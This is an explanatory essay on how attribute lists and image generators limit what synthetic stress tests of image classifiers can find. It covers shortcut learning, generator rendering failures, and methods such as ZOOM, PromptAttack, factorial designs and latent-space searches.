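# How Attribute Lists and Image Generators Limit What Synthetic Stress Tests Can Find

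## How a synthetic stress test works and where it can miss a failure

A synthetic stress test examines what a trained machine-learning model, called the target model, bases its decisions on. The tester uses a second model, called the generator, to create or edit pictures, varies some feature of them, and checks whether the target model's answers change with it. Most target models in this literature are image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cow" or "pneumonia" to a picture. Testers most often check them for a fault called a shortcut.

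### Shortcuts and ordinary test sets

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a classifier can label most of them correctly by detecting grass. Such a classifier does well on cows in a pasture but fails on a cow on a beach, an example used in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020).

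Testing on new pictures usually does not catch this, because developers normally collect one pool of labelled images, split it at random, train on one part and test on the other. If the cows in the pool stand on grass, they stand on grass in both parts. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version of the problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three work on test pictures with the same layout, so you cannot tell from a good score which one the network uses. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned position.

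Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that validation and test splits often contain the same correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high during development and may drop sharply only after deployment. Their examples include a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

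Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, measured the gap using classifiers that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They built into the training data an artificial link between effusion and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at ten levels of strength. On real images, all ten models scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on the usual measure, AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one). The researchers then used a generator to redraw the X-rays as if taken from the other direction. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no artificial link to 47% with the strongest. A changed prediction doesn't by itself prove that a classifier uses a shortcut, since 11% changed even without the artificial link, presumably in some cases because the edit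 disturbed something else in the image.

### The steps of a test

Suppose a target model recognises cows and a tester wants to know whether it can recognise them on beaches. The tester first chooses an attribute to vary, here the background. The attributes that a test can vary or name make up its attribute vocabulary, which may come from a person, a dataset's labels or a language model. In their main experiments, Xing and colleagues could vary the view, the patient's sex, the patient's age and the effusion itself, because the dataset recorded those four attributes.

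The generator then produces the images. It can make new ones from a description, some of cows on beaches and some of cows with no background specified, or it can edit an existing photograph into a counterfactual image, in which one attribute changes and the rest should stay the same. Xing and colleagues edit an X-ray by running their generator backwards to find the random noise that would have produced it. They then change the recorded view and run the generator forwards from the same noise, which preserves the patient's anatomy at least approximately.

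The target model then labels everything, and the tester compares. With edited pairs this means counting how often the answer changes. With newly made pictures it means comparing failure rates. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, write the criterion as an inequality. For a classifier $f$, a true label $y$ and a description $z$, the description marks a failure if

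$$P(f(x) \neq y \mid z, y) > P(f(x) \neq y \mid y),$$

that is, if pictures $x$ of the object that fit the description go wrong more often than pictures of the object in general.

The comparison is reliable only to the extent that everything else is held constant. If the beach cows are also smaller and further from the camera, size may be the true cause of the errors. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of unrequested change a confounding shift.

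### Generators, captioners and CLIP

The older type of generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN), consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the other learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones. After training, only the first is needed to make pictures. All its possible input lists form its latent space, where nearby points produce similar pictures. Moving in a certain direction in that space may change one recognisable thing, such as the age of a face, but it often changes several at once.

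Text-to-image diffusion models work from a written prompt. They start with pure noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. At each step a network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_{\text{text}}$) and once without it ($\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$), and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{text}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}), \quad w > 1.$$

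A larger $w$ ties the picture more closely to the prompt. It cannot supply what the network never learned to draw.

A captioning model turns pictures into text, which testers use to look for patterns in failures. If the target model gets fifty pictures wrong, testers can have the captioning model describe each one. Phrases that recur in the descriptions are possible explanations for the failures.

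CLIP is a model that places pictures and texts in a common space. It was trained on captioned pictures to put matching pairs close together and mismatched pairs far apart. A program can therefore compute a score for how similar a picture is to a phrase such as "a photo on the beach", and use such scores to discard bad pictures or find words that fit a group of pictures.

### Four places to lose a failure

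The most basic way a synthetic stress test can miss a real failure is that nobody proposes the condition under which the target model fails. This happens with unanticipated shortcuts, which nobody named as suspects before the test. A list based on suspicions will include such a shortcut only by luck, or because the list is very broad.

If a condition is on the attribute list, the generator still has to render it. The rendering rate is the share of generated images that show the requested condition. If a prompt for a cow on a beach produces a cow in a meadow, the image tests nothing new. If the tester then mistakes it for a beach scene, a correct prediction by the target model is wrongly counted as a success on beach images.

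Because generators make mistakes, testers often filter the pictures automatically, and the share that survives is called the yield. Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to check each picture once for the object and once for the requested condition, on classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The yield was 92.6% for plain pictures of the object, 73.2% for the object in snow, 48.3% in rain and 29.9% for the object together with a person. Under the harder conditions some classes could end up with no pictures, and the team left any class with fewer than five out of its accuracy figures. The filter surely removed some bad pictures, but its threshold for the object was the 20th percentile of real ImageNet photographs of the same class, so a fifth of those photographs would have failed too. Among valid pictures, the odd-looking ones are probably the most likely to fall below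 the threshold, and one would also expect a classifier to make more errors on them.

Finally, a person or a program has to identify and name what the surviving failures have in common. Wiles and colleagues describe a case where this step went wrong. Their target model had labelled a crayfish as a chainlink fence, and they found the reason obvious when they looked at the picture. The captioner described the crayfish as orange, facing the camera and having two antennae, none of which explains the fence label.

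The chance of discovery is the product of these steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{proposed}) \times P(\text{shown} \mid \text{proposed}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{proposed, shown}) \times P(\text{named} \mid \text{proposed, shown, kept})$$

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.06, so the test would miss this failure 94 times in 100 even though none of the four values is very low. A perfect generator would raise the result to 0.15. If the filter and report were also perfect, it would rise only to 0.5, because the condition would still be proposed only half the time. The formula also slightly overestimates the chance of finding the failure, since it assumes that the target model fails on a generated picture just as it would on a real one.

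### What a generator seldom shows and what it cannot show

Low rendering rates have two causes. One is that a generator seldom shows some conditions unless the prompt asks for them. Wiles and colleagues note that a prompt for a lawnmower might almost never produce one falling from the sky, although ImageNet contains such a photograph. Generators can also show a rare condition too often. Of 100 crayfish they generated, 9 were blue, a colour that by one estimate occurs in one crayfish in 10,000. Generator bias is this tendency, learned from the training data, to show some conditions too often and others too rarely. When a condition is shown too rarely, naming it in the prompt can help, and so can generating more pictures. If a condition appears in a share $r$ of pictures, at least one of $n$ independent pictures will show it with probability $1-(1-r)^n$, which for $r = 0.01$ and 500 pictures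 is above 99%.

Other conditions a generator cannot show even when asked. There $r$ stays at zero, and neither more pictures nor a better prompt will help.

Clocks are an easy way to test whether an image generator draws what the prompt specifies, because watch advertisements nearly always show 10:10 and anyone can check the hands. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image models for pictures of three clocks without specifying a time, and in 67% of the pictures all three clocks showed 10:10. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 current models in that group to draw clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34% of pictures when the prompt gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described the position of each hand in words, so the more detailed prompt did not help.

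Results for individual models show the difference between a habit and an inability more clearly than the averages do. Seedream 5 Pro had a strong habit but no inability. It put 24 of 27 clocks at 10:10 when no time was given, then got all nine pictures right when the prompt gave the time in digits. Ideogram 4.5 had hardly any habit, with 6 of 27 clocks at 10:10, but got none of nine right on request (and none of 18 on a second platform). Eleven of the 20 models got none of their nine pictures fully right from digits, though one of them, Nano Banana Pro, managed 3 of 18 on the second platform. Nine pictures per model is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. When Cazzaniga attached a drawing of the correct dials, the share of fully correct pictures rose to 75%, and Ideogram 4.5 went from none to seven of nine, while Krea 2 stayed at zero. Some models that fail from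 text alone can therefore succeed with a drawing, but that doesn't help a stress test that steers its generator only by text. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) also found that 10:10 was the most common time in all four generators counted, at 26% to 48% of readable clocks, even though the prompts requested various times.

Generators render many conditions only some of the time. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes in which the generator Qwen-Image tends to draw a social stereotype unasked. Where that default was strongest, prompts that requested the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, while prompts that requested its opposite succeeded 54% of the time. The stereotype appeared anyway in 31% of the pictures that were supposed to show the opposite. Rendering rates can also be hard to measure. In the same study,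 the models that judged the pictures mostly could not identify attributes such as nationality or sexual orientation, so a low rate for these attributes may reflect the judge as much as the generator.

Generators have the same problem with unusual combinations. In *DCR*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) asked the video generator Mochi for a rainbow at night and got one in daytime. They asked for a snowy beach and got a beach without snow. When they replaced the rare element in a prompt with its common counterpart, the output closely matched what the generator had made from the original prompt. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that generators still can't produce some rare concepts even when a language model rewrites the prompt.

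### Clean results and planted shortcuts

Others can check a failure that a test finds. If the target model appears to fail on beach cows, anyone can photograph cows on beaches to check whether the failure is real or the result of a confounding shift or a quirk of the generator. A clean result gives them nothing comparable to check, because the model may be sound or the failure may have been lost at any of the four steps. If the tester initially saw a 50% chance that the model had the failure, and the test has the invented 0.06 probability of catching it and never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 48%.

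Wiles and colleagues concede that their search for failures "cannot prove their absence", though they add that meaningful guarantees would be possible if the generator matched the true distribution of images. In medical imaging, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) similarly limits its claim to specific shifts that the generator represents, rather than everything a hospital may later encounter.

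The four probabilities are hard to estimate for a given test because nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's real failures to compare with the test's findings. Researchers therefore plant a known shortcut in a model during training and check whether the test finds it. Xing and colleagues used the X-ray view as the shortcut. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) planted a correlation of 0.7 between medical support devices and the absence of a collapsed lung.

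Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, took the idea furthest for methods that search existing pictures for groups on which a classifier fails. They trained classifiers on simple drawings of squares, circles and other shapes, and mislabelled chosen groups so that the classifiers would fail on exactly those groups. The best method recovered 88% of the planted failures. On real photographs, the best figure was 48%, under a more lenient criterion. They left open whether failures planted by mislabelling resemble those that arise on their own, and planted shortcuts can make a method look better than it is.

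A check can also miss a failure if the person running it doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training data. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation method, which try to show what a model bases its decision on, would reveal the artefacts to a user who had not been told about them. The methods were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to notice, such as a blurred background.

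## When the auditor writes the list of attributes: ZOOM and combination testing

The most direct way to get an attribute vocabulary is to have the auditor write it. Zero-shot Model Diagnosis (ZOOM), a 2023 method, tests whatever attributes a user types. Other methods systematically test combinations of attributes from a written list. All of these methods can show which listed attributes affect a target model, but they can't test an attribute the auditor left off the list.

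### Face audits limited to dataset labels

Before ZOOM, auditors often took their list of attributes from a dataset. Several used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for the presence or absence of 40 facial attributes. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a classifier that detects smiles. They located labelled photographs in the latent space of a GAN and trained a simple classifier to separate those with an attribute, such as heavy makeup, from those without it. To edit that attribute in a face, they moved the face's position in the latent space at right angles to the dividing line. The smile classifier's predictions changed with edits to age, makeup, hair colour and stubble, although the mouths looked nearly the same to the researchers.

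Denton and colleagues point out that their edits also reflect how CelebA defines and annotates each attribute. Because makeup and beards rarely occur together in the dataset, the makeup edit sometimes removed a beard or changed the hair. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, used a causal graph to handle related attributes, so making a face older can also turn its hair grey. They found that a classifier trained on CelebA's "attractive" label was biased with respect to skin and hair colour. The auditor must supply the graph as well as the attributes. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used similar attribute edits to fool a gender classifier. None of these audits could have exposed a classifier that relied on the colour of the backdrop, because CelebA has no label for it.

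### How ZOOM turns typed words into edits

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for labels. If a user types "eyeglasses", its method, ZOOM, uses CLIP to encode the phrases "a face with eyeglasses" and "a face", then subtracts the second encoding from the first. The difference is a direction in CLIP's space that represents eyeglasses alone.

ZOOM then uses an earlier tool, StyleCLIP, to translate this direction into settings for StyleGAN, a type of GAN with many internal controls that affect different aspects of a picture. StyleCLIP changes one control at a time, encodes the resulting pictures with CLIP and records the direction in which each control moves the encodings. ZOOM keeps only the controls that clearly affect the typed attribute, which gives an edit direction $\Delta s_i$ for each typed attribute $i$.

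With $N$ attributes, the edited picture is

$$\hat{x} = G\left(s + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \frac{\Delta s_i}{\lVert \Delta s_i \rVert}\right),$$

where $G$ is the generator, $s$ holds the settings of the original picture and $w_i$ is the strength of each edit, which can be negative. ZOOM adjusts the strengths step by step to push the target model towards the opposite answer. It needs the target model's gradients for this, that is, information about how small changes in the picture affect the output.

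Two penalties and a limit restrain the search. One penalty keeps the overall structure of the picture close to the original. The other uses CLIP to check that the attribute the target model is supposed to detect hasn't changed, so that ZOOM cannot fool an eyeglasses detector by taking the glasses off. The limit on the strengths prevents distorted pictures. Luo and colleagues asked 34 people whether the edited pictures kept their true labels. They said yes 91% to 94% of the time for faces and 88% to 90% for animals, so a small share of the flipped answers may have been correct responses to a real change.

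### Why one bar is always the highest

To compare attributes, ZOOM varies them one at a time and computes a sensitivity score for each:

$$h_i = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x) - f(\hat{x}_i)\bigr|.$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the target model assigns to its answer, $x$ is the original picture and $\hat{x}_i$ is the most damaging version that the search found by varying attribute $i$ alone. The score is the average size of the change in $f$. ZOOM normalises the scores and draws them as a bar chart. For a classifier that tells cats from dogs, the highest bars were for green eyes and vertical pupils. For an eyeglasses detector, bushy eyebrows stood out, perhaps because eyebrows and glasses sit close together.

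Luo and colleagues don't give the formula for the normalisation, but the usual one divides each score by the total:

$$\tilde{h}_i = \frac{h_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_j}.$$

The bars then add up to 1, so at least one of them must reach $1/N$. With eight typed attributes, at least one will always get 12.5% or more, whatever the target model does. Suppose three attributes have raw scores of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.30 for one model and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 for another. Both charts show bars of 50%, 25% and 25%, even though the second model hardly reacts to anything on the list and may depend entirely on something that nobody typed. Publishing the raw scores would reveal the difference.

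Raw scores have a weakness too, because even an irrelevant attribute will usually score somewhat above zero. ZOOM searches for the strongest effect and then averages the absolute sizes of the changes. Denton and colleagues averaged changes with their signs, so random rises and falls tend to cancel out.

An attribute can also get a high raw score because its edit changes something else. If the edit for "lipstick" also brightens the whole picture and the target model depends on brightness, lipstick gets a high score. Luo and colleagues checked for such side effects by using CLIP to measure all the typed attributes in 1,000 pictures before and after each edit. The intended attribute usually changed most. This check only covers side effects on other typed attributes, and it relies on the same CLIP model that produced the edit directions.

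### What a longer list adds

Luo and colleagues also measured how often ZOOM could flip a classifier's answer by varying all the typed attributes together. They started with five (bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin and a pointy nose) and added three more one by one.

| Attributes on the list | Age classifier flipped | Big-lips classifier flipped |
|---|---|---|
| First five | 61.95% | 83.47% |
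| With beard added | 72.08% | 90.07% |
| With smiling added | 87.47% | 96.27% |
| With lipstick added | 90.96% | 94.07% |

For the age classifier, the three extra words raised the rate by 29 percentage points, and "smiling" accounted for more than half of that increase. An auditor who had stopped after five words would have missed those flips and had no way of knowing it. A list of eight words, or even eighty, could also miss flips without the auditor knowing.

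The small drop for the lips classifier presumably occurred because the search had more directions to explore in a limited number of steps. In principle, the search could have left lipstick at zero strength and kept every flip it already had. When the researchers allowed 200 steps, the rate rose slightly to 94.87%.

To check whether the bar chart identifies the right attribute, Luo and colleagues planted a shortcut. They trained an age classifier on 20,200 CelebA pictures, of which 10,000 showed young people with bangs, 10,000 showed older people without bangs, and 100 showed each of the other two combinations. A classifier that used only bangs would be right on 99% of this training set. ZOOM correctly gave bangs the highest bar. A comparison method using a generator trained on 15 labelled CelebA attributes also put bangs first, but gave the other attributes lower bars than ZOOM did. The researchers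 think the labelled generator does this because it separates attributes more cleanly, which suggests that some of ZOOM's smaller bars come from side effects of the edits.

Bangs were on the typed list, so the experiment shows that ZOOM can identify the responsible attribute when the list includes it. Luo and colleagues do not report a run with bangs taken off the list. By the arithmetic above, some other attribute would then have had the highest bar. Such a run would have been informative because it would have shown whether anything in the output warns the user that the responsible attribute is missing.

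The ZOOM paper states three limitations. First, the user must know the subject well enough to type relevant attributes, which the paper calls "a small price to pay" for doing without a labelled test set. Second, the StyleGAN generator has trouble with pictures unlike its training data. Third, ZOOM depends on CLIP, which the paper assumes is unbiased and covers every relevant attribute. ZOOM's successor, UMO, addresses the first limitation by searching without a typed list.

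The researchers also retrained classifiers on ZOOM's pictures. Afterward, the age classifier kept its answer on 96% of edited pictures, up from 9%, and its accuracy on CelebA barely changed. But they tested it with the same kind of edit they had trained it on, so the improvement is weak evidence of robustness to attributes the auditor didn't list.

### Searching for rare combinations

Some failures appear only when several attributes occur together, so a test that varies one attribute at a time will miss them. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptAttack, a method for finding these failures. Domain experts first list several dimensions and the possible values of each. These define the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system has to work. A program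 then inserts one value from each dimension into a prompt, and the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion generates images from it.

For each combination $z$ of an object $y$, the method generates $n$ pictures and estimates the risk as

$$R(z) \approx \operatorname{median}_{i=1,\dots,n}\bigl(1 - f(y \mid x_i)\bigr),$$

where $f(y \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the target model gives to the correct label. The median keeps a few badly drawn pictures from dominating the result. It can also hide a real failure if it affects fewer than half of the pictures and the model is confident and correct on the others.

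In the main experiment the object was a minivan. Metzen and colleagues list 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds in their appendix, counting an "unspecified" option in most dimensions. That makes 18,720 combinations, and at 16 pictures each a full test would need about 300,000 pictures. They tested 1,230 combinations instead, chosen so that every trio of values from three different dimensions appeared at least once. This is close to the minimum, since colour, weather and background alone have 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 trios, and each needs its own combination.

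The best example of what they found is a small orange minivan, seen from behind, in front of a snowy forest. The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows. For rear views with only one of the other features (small, orange, snow or forest), the rate was never above 3%. Metzen and colleagues suggest that orange paint and snowy forests are more common in pictures of snowplows than of minivans, and that a rear view doesn't show that the plough is missing. Probably nobody would have suspected this combination beforehand, so PromptAttack did find something unanticipated. But every value in the combination was on the list, and the search could not have found a failure that depended on something missing from the list, such as the time of day, dirt on the car or objects in front of it.

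The researchers also checked the finding on real photographs. They picked 16 that matched the description from a large public collection, and the five classifiers they tested labelled between 6 and 8 of these as snowplows. ConvNeXt-B mislabelled 6, the fewest of the five, but it had made the same mistake on only 1% of 400 generated pictures. Metzen and colleagues treat that 1% as evidence that the generated pictures did show minivans. The low rate also means that the synthetic test alone would almost have missed a failure that ConvNeXt-B has on real photographs. Sixteen hand-picked photographs can't give a precise rate, but a classifier with a true error rate of 1% would almost never get 6 of them wrong.

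Metzen and colleagues also tested whether classifiers confuse people with apes, because Google Photos had labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas in 2015. One classifier mislabelled 25% of generated pictures of old African men with long hair, and a larger version of the same model mislabelled 3%. For the larger version, the worst groups were mostly young Arab women, which the 2015 incident gave no reason to expect.

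To test how well the method covers its own list, the researchers took 100 combinations of car colour, background and car type, and compared prompts that named the combination with a plain prompt for a car. With the specific prompts, every combination made up at least 0.5% of the pictures (perfectly even coverage would be 1%), while with the plain prompt the rarest made up less than 0.01%. CLIP classified the pictures as showing the requested combination 89% of the time on average. That rate is high, but the combinations were easy ones, such as a red van in a desert.

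They also planted failures in a classifier that separates cars from trucks, so that it mislabelled cars with a certain colour, background and type. PromptAttack ranked the planted combination at or near the top when it used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and at least 16 pictures per combination. It did much worse with two newer versions of Stable Diffusion, which tended to spread the car's colour into the background. Like the bangs in the ZOOM test, the planted combinations all came from the list of attributes.

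Metzen and colleagues name three limits. If the generator fails to draw the requested object, the classifier may be right to reject the image, and the method will report a failure that doesn't exist. Some groups of images, such as those that share a geometric layout, are hard to describe in a prompt. And if the generator can't draw members of a marginalised group, the method can't detect that the classifier works badly for them.

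### The arithmetic of combinations

The number of combinations grows much faster than the list. Ten attributes with five values each give $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 combinations. But there are only 45 ways to choose two of the ten attributes, and each choice has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 pairs in all. Each test setting gives all ten attributes a value, so it covers 45 pairs. Covering all the pairs therefore takes at least 25 settings, and in practice somewhat more.

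Covering trios takes more settings. Ten attributes with five values each have 120 × 125 = 15,000 trios, and covering them all takes at least 125 settings. That minimum is still tiny compared with the nearly ten million possible settings.

A covering test is guaranteed to catch only failures that depend on a small number of values. In the minivan experiment, every trio of values appeared in at least one tested combination, so a failure that needed only three particular values was certain to come up. But the 1,230 tested combinations were just 6.6% of the total, so a failure that needed five particular values at once had only about a one in fifteen chance of being included.

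### Fractional factorial designs

Statisticians have long used a related technique to measure the effect of each factor from few trials. With seven factors of two values each, a full test needs $2^7$ = 128 runs, one for each combination of settings. MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* explains that eight runs are enough for a first screening if the tester accepts that the effects of single factors get mixed up with the effects of pairs.

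The tester codes the two values of each factor as +1 and −1. The runs cover all eight combinations of three factors, $A$, $B$ and $C$. The tester sets each of the remaining four factors to a product of some or all of those three, for example $D = AB$. To estimate a factor's effect, the tester subtracts the average result of the four runs at −1 from the average of the four runs at +1.

An invented version of the minivan case shows the price. Suppose a classifier mistakes 30% of minivans for snowplows when the van is orange and there is snow, and none otherwise. The viewpoint makes no difference, but the tester has assigned it to $D$. The eight runs then consist of these four patterns, each of which occurs twice:

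| Orange van ($A$) | Snow ($B$) | Rear view ($D = AB$) | Called a snowplow |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 30% |
| yes | no | no | 0% |
| no | yes | no | 0% |
| no | no | yes | 0% |

The average is 15% for orange vans and 0% for others. Snow and the rear view produce the same split, even though the rear view has no effect. An auditor can't tell from these eight runs whether the viewpoint matters or whether orange and snow matter only together.

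*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) applies such designs to synthetic tests of vision models. The tester generates pictures according to the design and measures the target model's error on each. For every factor, the method computes an $F$ statistic, which compares how much the error varies between the factor's values with how much it varies within them. Sarkar calls it a shortcut when a factor that should be irrelevant has a significant effect, and a gap in coverage when the model does badly on values that were rare or absent in training.

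One experiment used simple white shapes. The training set linked each type of shape to a horizontal position (squares on the left, ellipses in the middle, hearts on the right) and showed only 5 of 40 orientations. The audit flagged both planted problems, with $F$ = 45.9 for orientation but only 2.1 for position. A model that calls everything on the left a square is right about squares there and wrong about the other shapes. The same pattern holds in the middle and on the right, so the error averaged over all shapes is about the same at every position, which would explain the weak signal. The shortcut shows up clearly only if the tester looks at shape and position together, or tests one shape at a time, as Metzen and colleagues did with minivans. Sarkar acknowledges that the analysis concentrates on single factors and that strong interactions may call for larger designs.

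The audit also found significant effects of size and vertical position, although no shortcuts had been planted there. By Sarkar's rule these effects should count as shortcuts, but the results table doesn't mark them. Small shapes may be harder to recognise, and analysing errors is not enough to distinguish a hard condition from a shortcut.

According to the appendix, Sarkar ran the audits on balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 pictures, not on eight runs, so the experiments don't test how well a small design works. The appendix also labels an eight-run design for five factors "resolution IV", which JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs* defines as a design that doesn't mix any single factor's effect with the effect of a pair. Sarkar's design sets $D = AB$, which mixes the effect of $D$ with that of the pair $AB$, so it belongs in the weaker class, resolution III. The handbook of NIST, the US standards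 institute, gives an eight-run design that does reach resolution IV, but for only four factors.

No design, of any size, can estimate the effect of a factor left out of it. Suppose the error in run $i$ depends on listed factors $z_{ij}$ and on an unlisted factor $u_i$, all coded as ±1:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij} + \gamma u_i.$$

In a balanced design with $n$ runs, the estimate for listed factor $j$ is then

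$$\hat{\beta}_j = \beta_j + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{ij} u_i.$$

If the unlisted factor never changes, the sum is zero and the factor's effect $\gamma$ does not appear in any estimate. If it changes together with a listed factor, as in a confounding shift, $\gamma$ becomes part of that listed factor's estimate.

An experiment by Sarkar shows something similar. In one version of a generator, changing the drawing style also changed the object's size by up to 30%. Relative to a clean version, the $F$ statistic rose from 2.4 to 7.1 for style and fell from 11.4 to 3.6 for size. Some of the effect of size was counted as an effect of style. Sarkar presents this as a way to detect faulty generators, but it requires a clean generator for comparison, which few auditors will have. Sarkar also lists as a limitation that the method audits only factors the generator exposes as controls.

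### Does every diagnosis need prior knowledge?

The best defence of attribute lists is in an appendix to Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*. Their method uses no image generator. It works on classifiers that take CLIP's encodings as input and can therefore label a sentence as if it were a picture. The researchers combine attributes into sentences such as "a photo of a [species] in the [place]" and look for ones the classifier gets wrong.

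Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for relying on a list. People who know a task can usually name sensible attributes, such as weather and traffic for a self-driving car. A list costs much less than a large collection of labelled pictures, and its results are easy to read because every group comes with a description. Users can also improve the list as they learn from the results. Above all, the researchers compare the process to software testing, where there is "generally no free lunch", and say that nobody can build a general method that diagnoses any task without prior knowledge.

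They add that they did not hand-pick their attributes but took the ones already known from how each dataset was made. This answers the suspicion that they adjusted the list until it worked, but it also guaranteed that the list included the attributes behind the classifier's errors. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Their two attributes were species and place. They correctly found that the classifier had trouble with waterbirds on land, and predicted an accuracy of 32.6% where real pictures gave 32.3%. Because place was already on the list, the method only had to measure the problem. The prediction was far less accurate in a dataset of coloured shapes, where the sentences predicted 50% accuracy for pink triangles but the classifier got 99% of the real pictures right.

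Software testers, like auditors who write attribute lists, depend on somebody to think of the right cases. But software testers can measure which lines of a program their tests have never run, so they know where to look next. Auditors have no such measure for an attribute list, because nobody has a complete inventory of the ways in which pictures can differ. The even coverage that Metzen and colleagues report covers only the dimensions they wrote down.

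Every method needs some prior knowledge, but the amount varies a great deal. Wiles and colleagues started their open-ended search from the name of an object and described the failures afterwards, whereas ZOOM needs the user to name the attributes suspected of causing failures. Zhang and colleagues show that some kind of knowledge is unavoidable, but this doesn't mean an auditor has to know the possible causes in advance. They suggest having a language model write the descriptions, as LANCE and later methods do.

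Their defence is strongest when the auditor has a specific question. If a regulator wants to know whether a face classifier works equally well for all skin colours, then skin colour has to be on the list, and ignoring the colour of the backdrop isn't a flaw in the test. The defence is weakest when somebody takes a clean result as evidence that the classifier has no shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues don't claim this, and they accept that a first list may miss important errors and that their method has difficulty with features that are hard to put into words, such as texture or an object's orientation.

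An audit's results can still suggest that its list is incomplete. All 1,000 pictures of the small orange minivan came from the same prompt, but ViT-B/16 classified about 700 correctly. The listed values were the same every time, so they cannot explain the difference unless the generator left the snow or the forest out of some pictures. Otherwise, the cause must be something missing from the list, and comparing the misclassified pictures with the rest would be a good way to start looking for it.

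## When the search runs inside a generator: UMO and its predecessors

Instead of writing a list of attributes, an auditor can have a program search a generator's latent space for the change that most affects the target model. A person or another program then has to name that change. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, favour searching before naming because experts tend to suspect legally protected attributes such as age and gender, and may overlook others such as hair length. Unsupervised Model Diagnosis (UMO), a 2024 method, also automates the naming, so the user only has to supply the target model. Such searches have found things that nobody suspected. But they can find only changes that the generator can produce, and UMO can report only words from a list that a language model wrote beforehand.

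### When people name the change

Li and Xu's program takes a random picture from a generator and moves through latent space in a straight line, which produces a row of $N$ gradually changing pictures $x_1, \dots, x_N$. It then measures how much the target model's output $f$ varies along the row:

$$V = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\bigl|f(x_{i+1}) - f(x_i)\bigr|.$$

The program adjusts the direction of the line to make $V$ as large as possible. With a gender classifier, the easiest way is to turn pictures of women into pictures of men, which reveals nothing. A penalty therefore steers the search away from directions that change the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect, and users can extend the penalty to biases they already know about. People then look at the rows of pictures and say what changes.

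Some of the results were attributes that nobody had proposed in advance and hardly anyone would have listed. A tower classifier's confidence depended on whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower, a bedroom classifier's depended on the number of beds, and a cat classifier's depended on the shade of the fur. These were the most common answers when ten people named the changes, although they could also answer "cannot tell". The evidence comes only from generated pictures.

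The measurements are much less convincing than the examples. Li and Xu planted biases in classifiers for two sets of simple pictures and compared the direction they found with the true direction of the planted attribute, using the absolute cosine of the angle between them, where 1 is a perfect match. The averages were 0.23 and 0.17, below the average of about 0.26 for a random direction in these ten-dimensional latent spaces. Strengthening the planted link from 75% to 99% on the first set raised the average only from 0.23 to 0.25. On faces, where the latent space had 512 dimensions and a random direction would average about 0.04, the averages were 0.06 and 0.17 for two gender classifiers. Both are better than chance, but most of the second figure comes from a single setting that scored 0.28.

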